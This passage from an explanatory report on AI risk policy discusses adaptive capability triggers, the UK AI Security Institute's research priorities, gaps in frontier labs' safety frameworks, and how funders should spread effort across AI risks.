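Fixed triggers can also become outdated, and developers can game them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends procedures for replacing a measure as well as for changing its threshold. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) draws on bank regulation to propose a Capability Surge Index, which would tighten requirements on developers when AI improves unusually fast and relax them in calmer periods. Developers would find it harder to time releases around a moving threshold. But a slow-growing risk can become serious without any surge, so a funder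 should track both its level and its growth rate.

### Who has such a policy?

The closest example is Britain's AI Security Institute. Its *Our Research Agenda*, which techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) dates to 6 May 2025, includes human influence and societal resilience alongside cyberattack, dual-use science, crime and autonomous systems. The institute chooses subjects by the severity of the harm, how much advanced AI worsens it, and whether a government body is best placed to help. It also researches measurement that serves every area, scans for new risks and says its list may change. This is a hedge managed by judgement, and outsiders can't tell which result would make the institute move staff from hacking to persuasion.

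OpenAI has part of such a system. Its research categories work as a watch list, and its five criteria determine when a capability qualifies for full tracking. Persuasion isn't on the watch list, so the system wouldn't catch a jump in that capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* also included a process for finding "unknown unknowns", dangers that fitted none of its categories.

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds that companies set the triggers in their safety policies separately for each hazard. None explicitly covers serious psychological harm to vulnerable users, or a crisis that spreads from one area to another, such as a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biology laboratory.

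### Can effort be spread too thinly?

A grant can be too small to achieve anything. Two researchers may be enough to follow other people's work on a risk, but not to run large experiments. In 2016 Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in one full-time person per cause, with one to three others to give informed feedback, and expected rapidly diminishing returns from adding more. His numbers are for people choosing grants, not testing AI models, but they are some evidence that a useful minimum can be small.

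Sarma and colleagues point out that almost any precaution looks justified if someone can imagine a bad enough disaster, and that money spent on such a hedge is no longer available for present problems. Funders who set a minimum level of monitoring should also set an upper limit, and they should drop an indicator if no plausible result would change their decisions.

Small donors have the least reason to hedge. Karnofsky doesn't recommend diversifying for someone giving $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest. Individual researchers also have little reason to hedge, since someone who splits a career between virology and network security may not become an expert in either.

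The division of effort across the whole field matters most. If seven of ten equally large funders specialise in A and three in B, the total comes close to the model's best split, and each funder still builds expertise. But someone has to check the total. If all ten separately concluded that A was more urgent and gave it everything, B would get nothing, even if every one of them thought B should get a third of the money.
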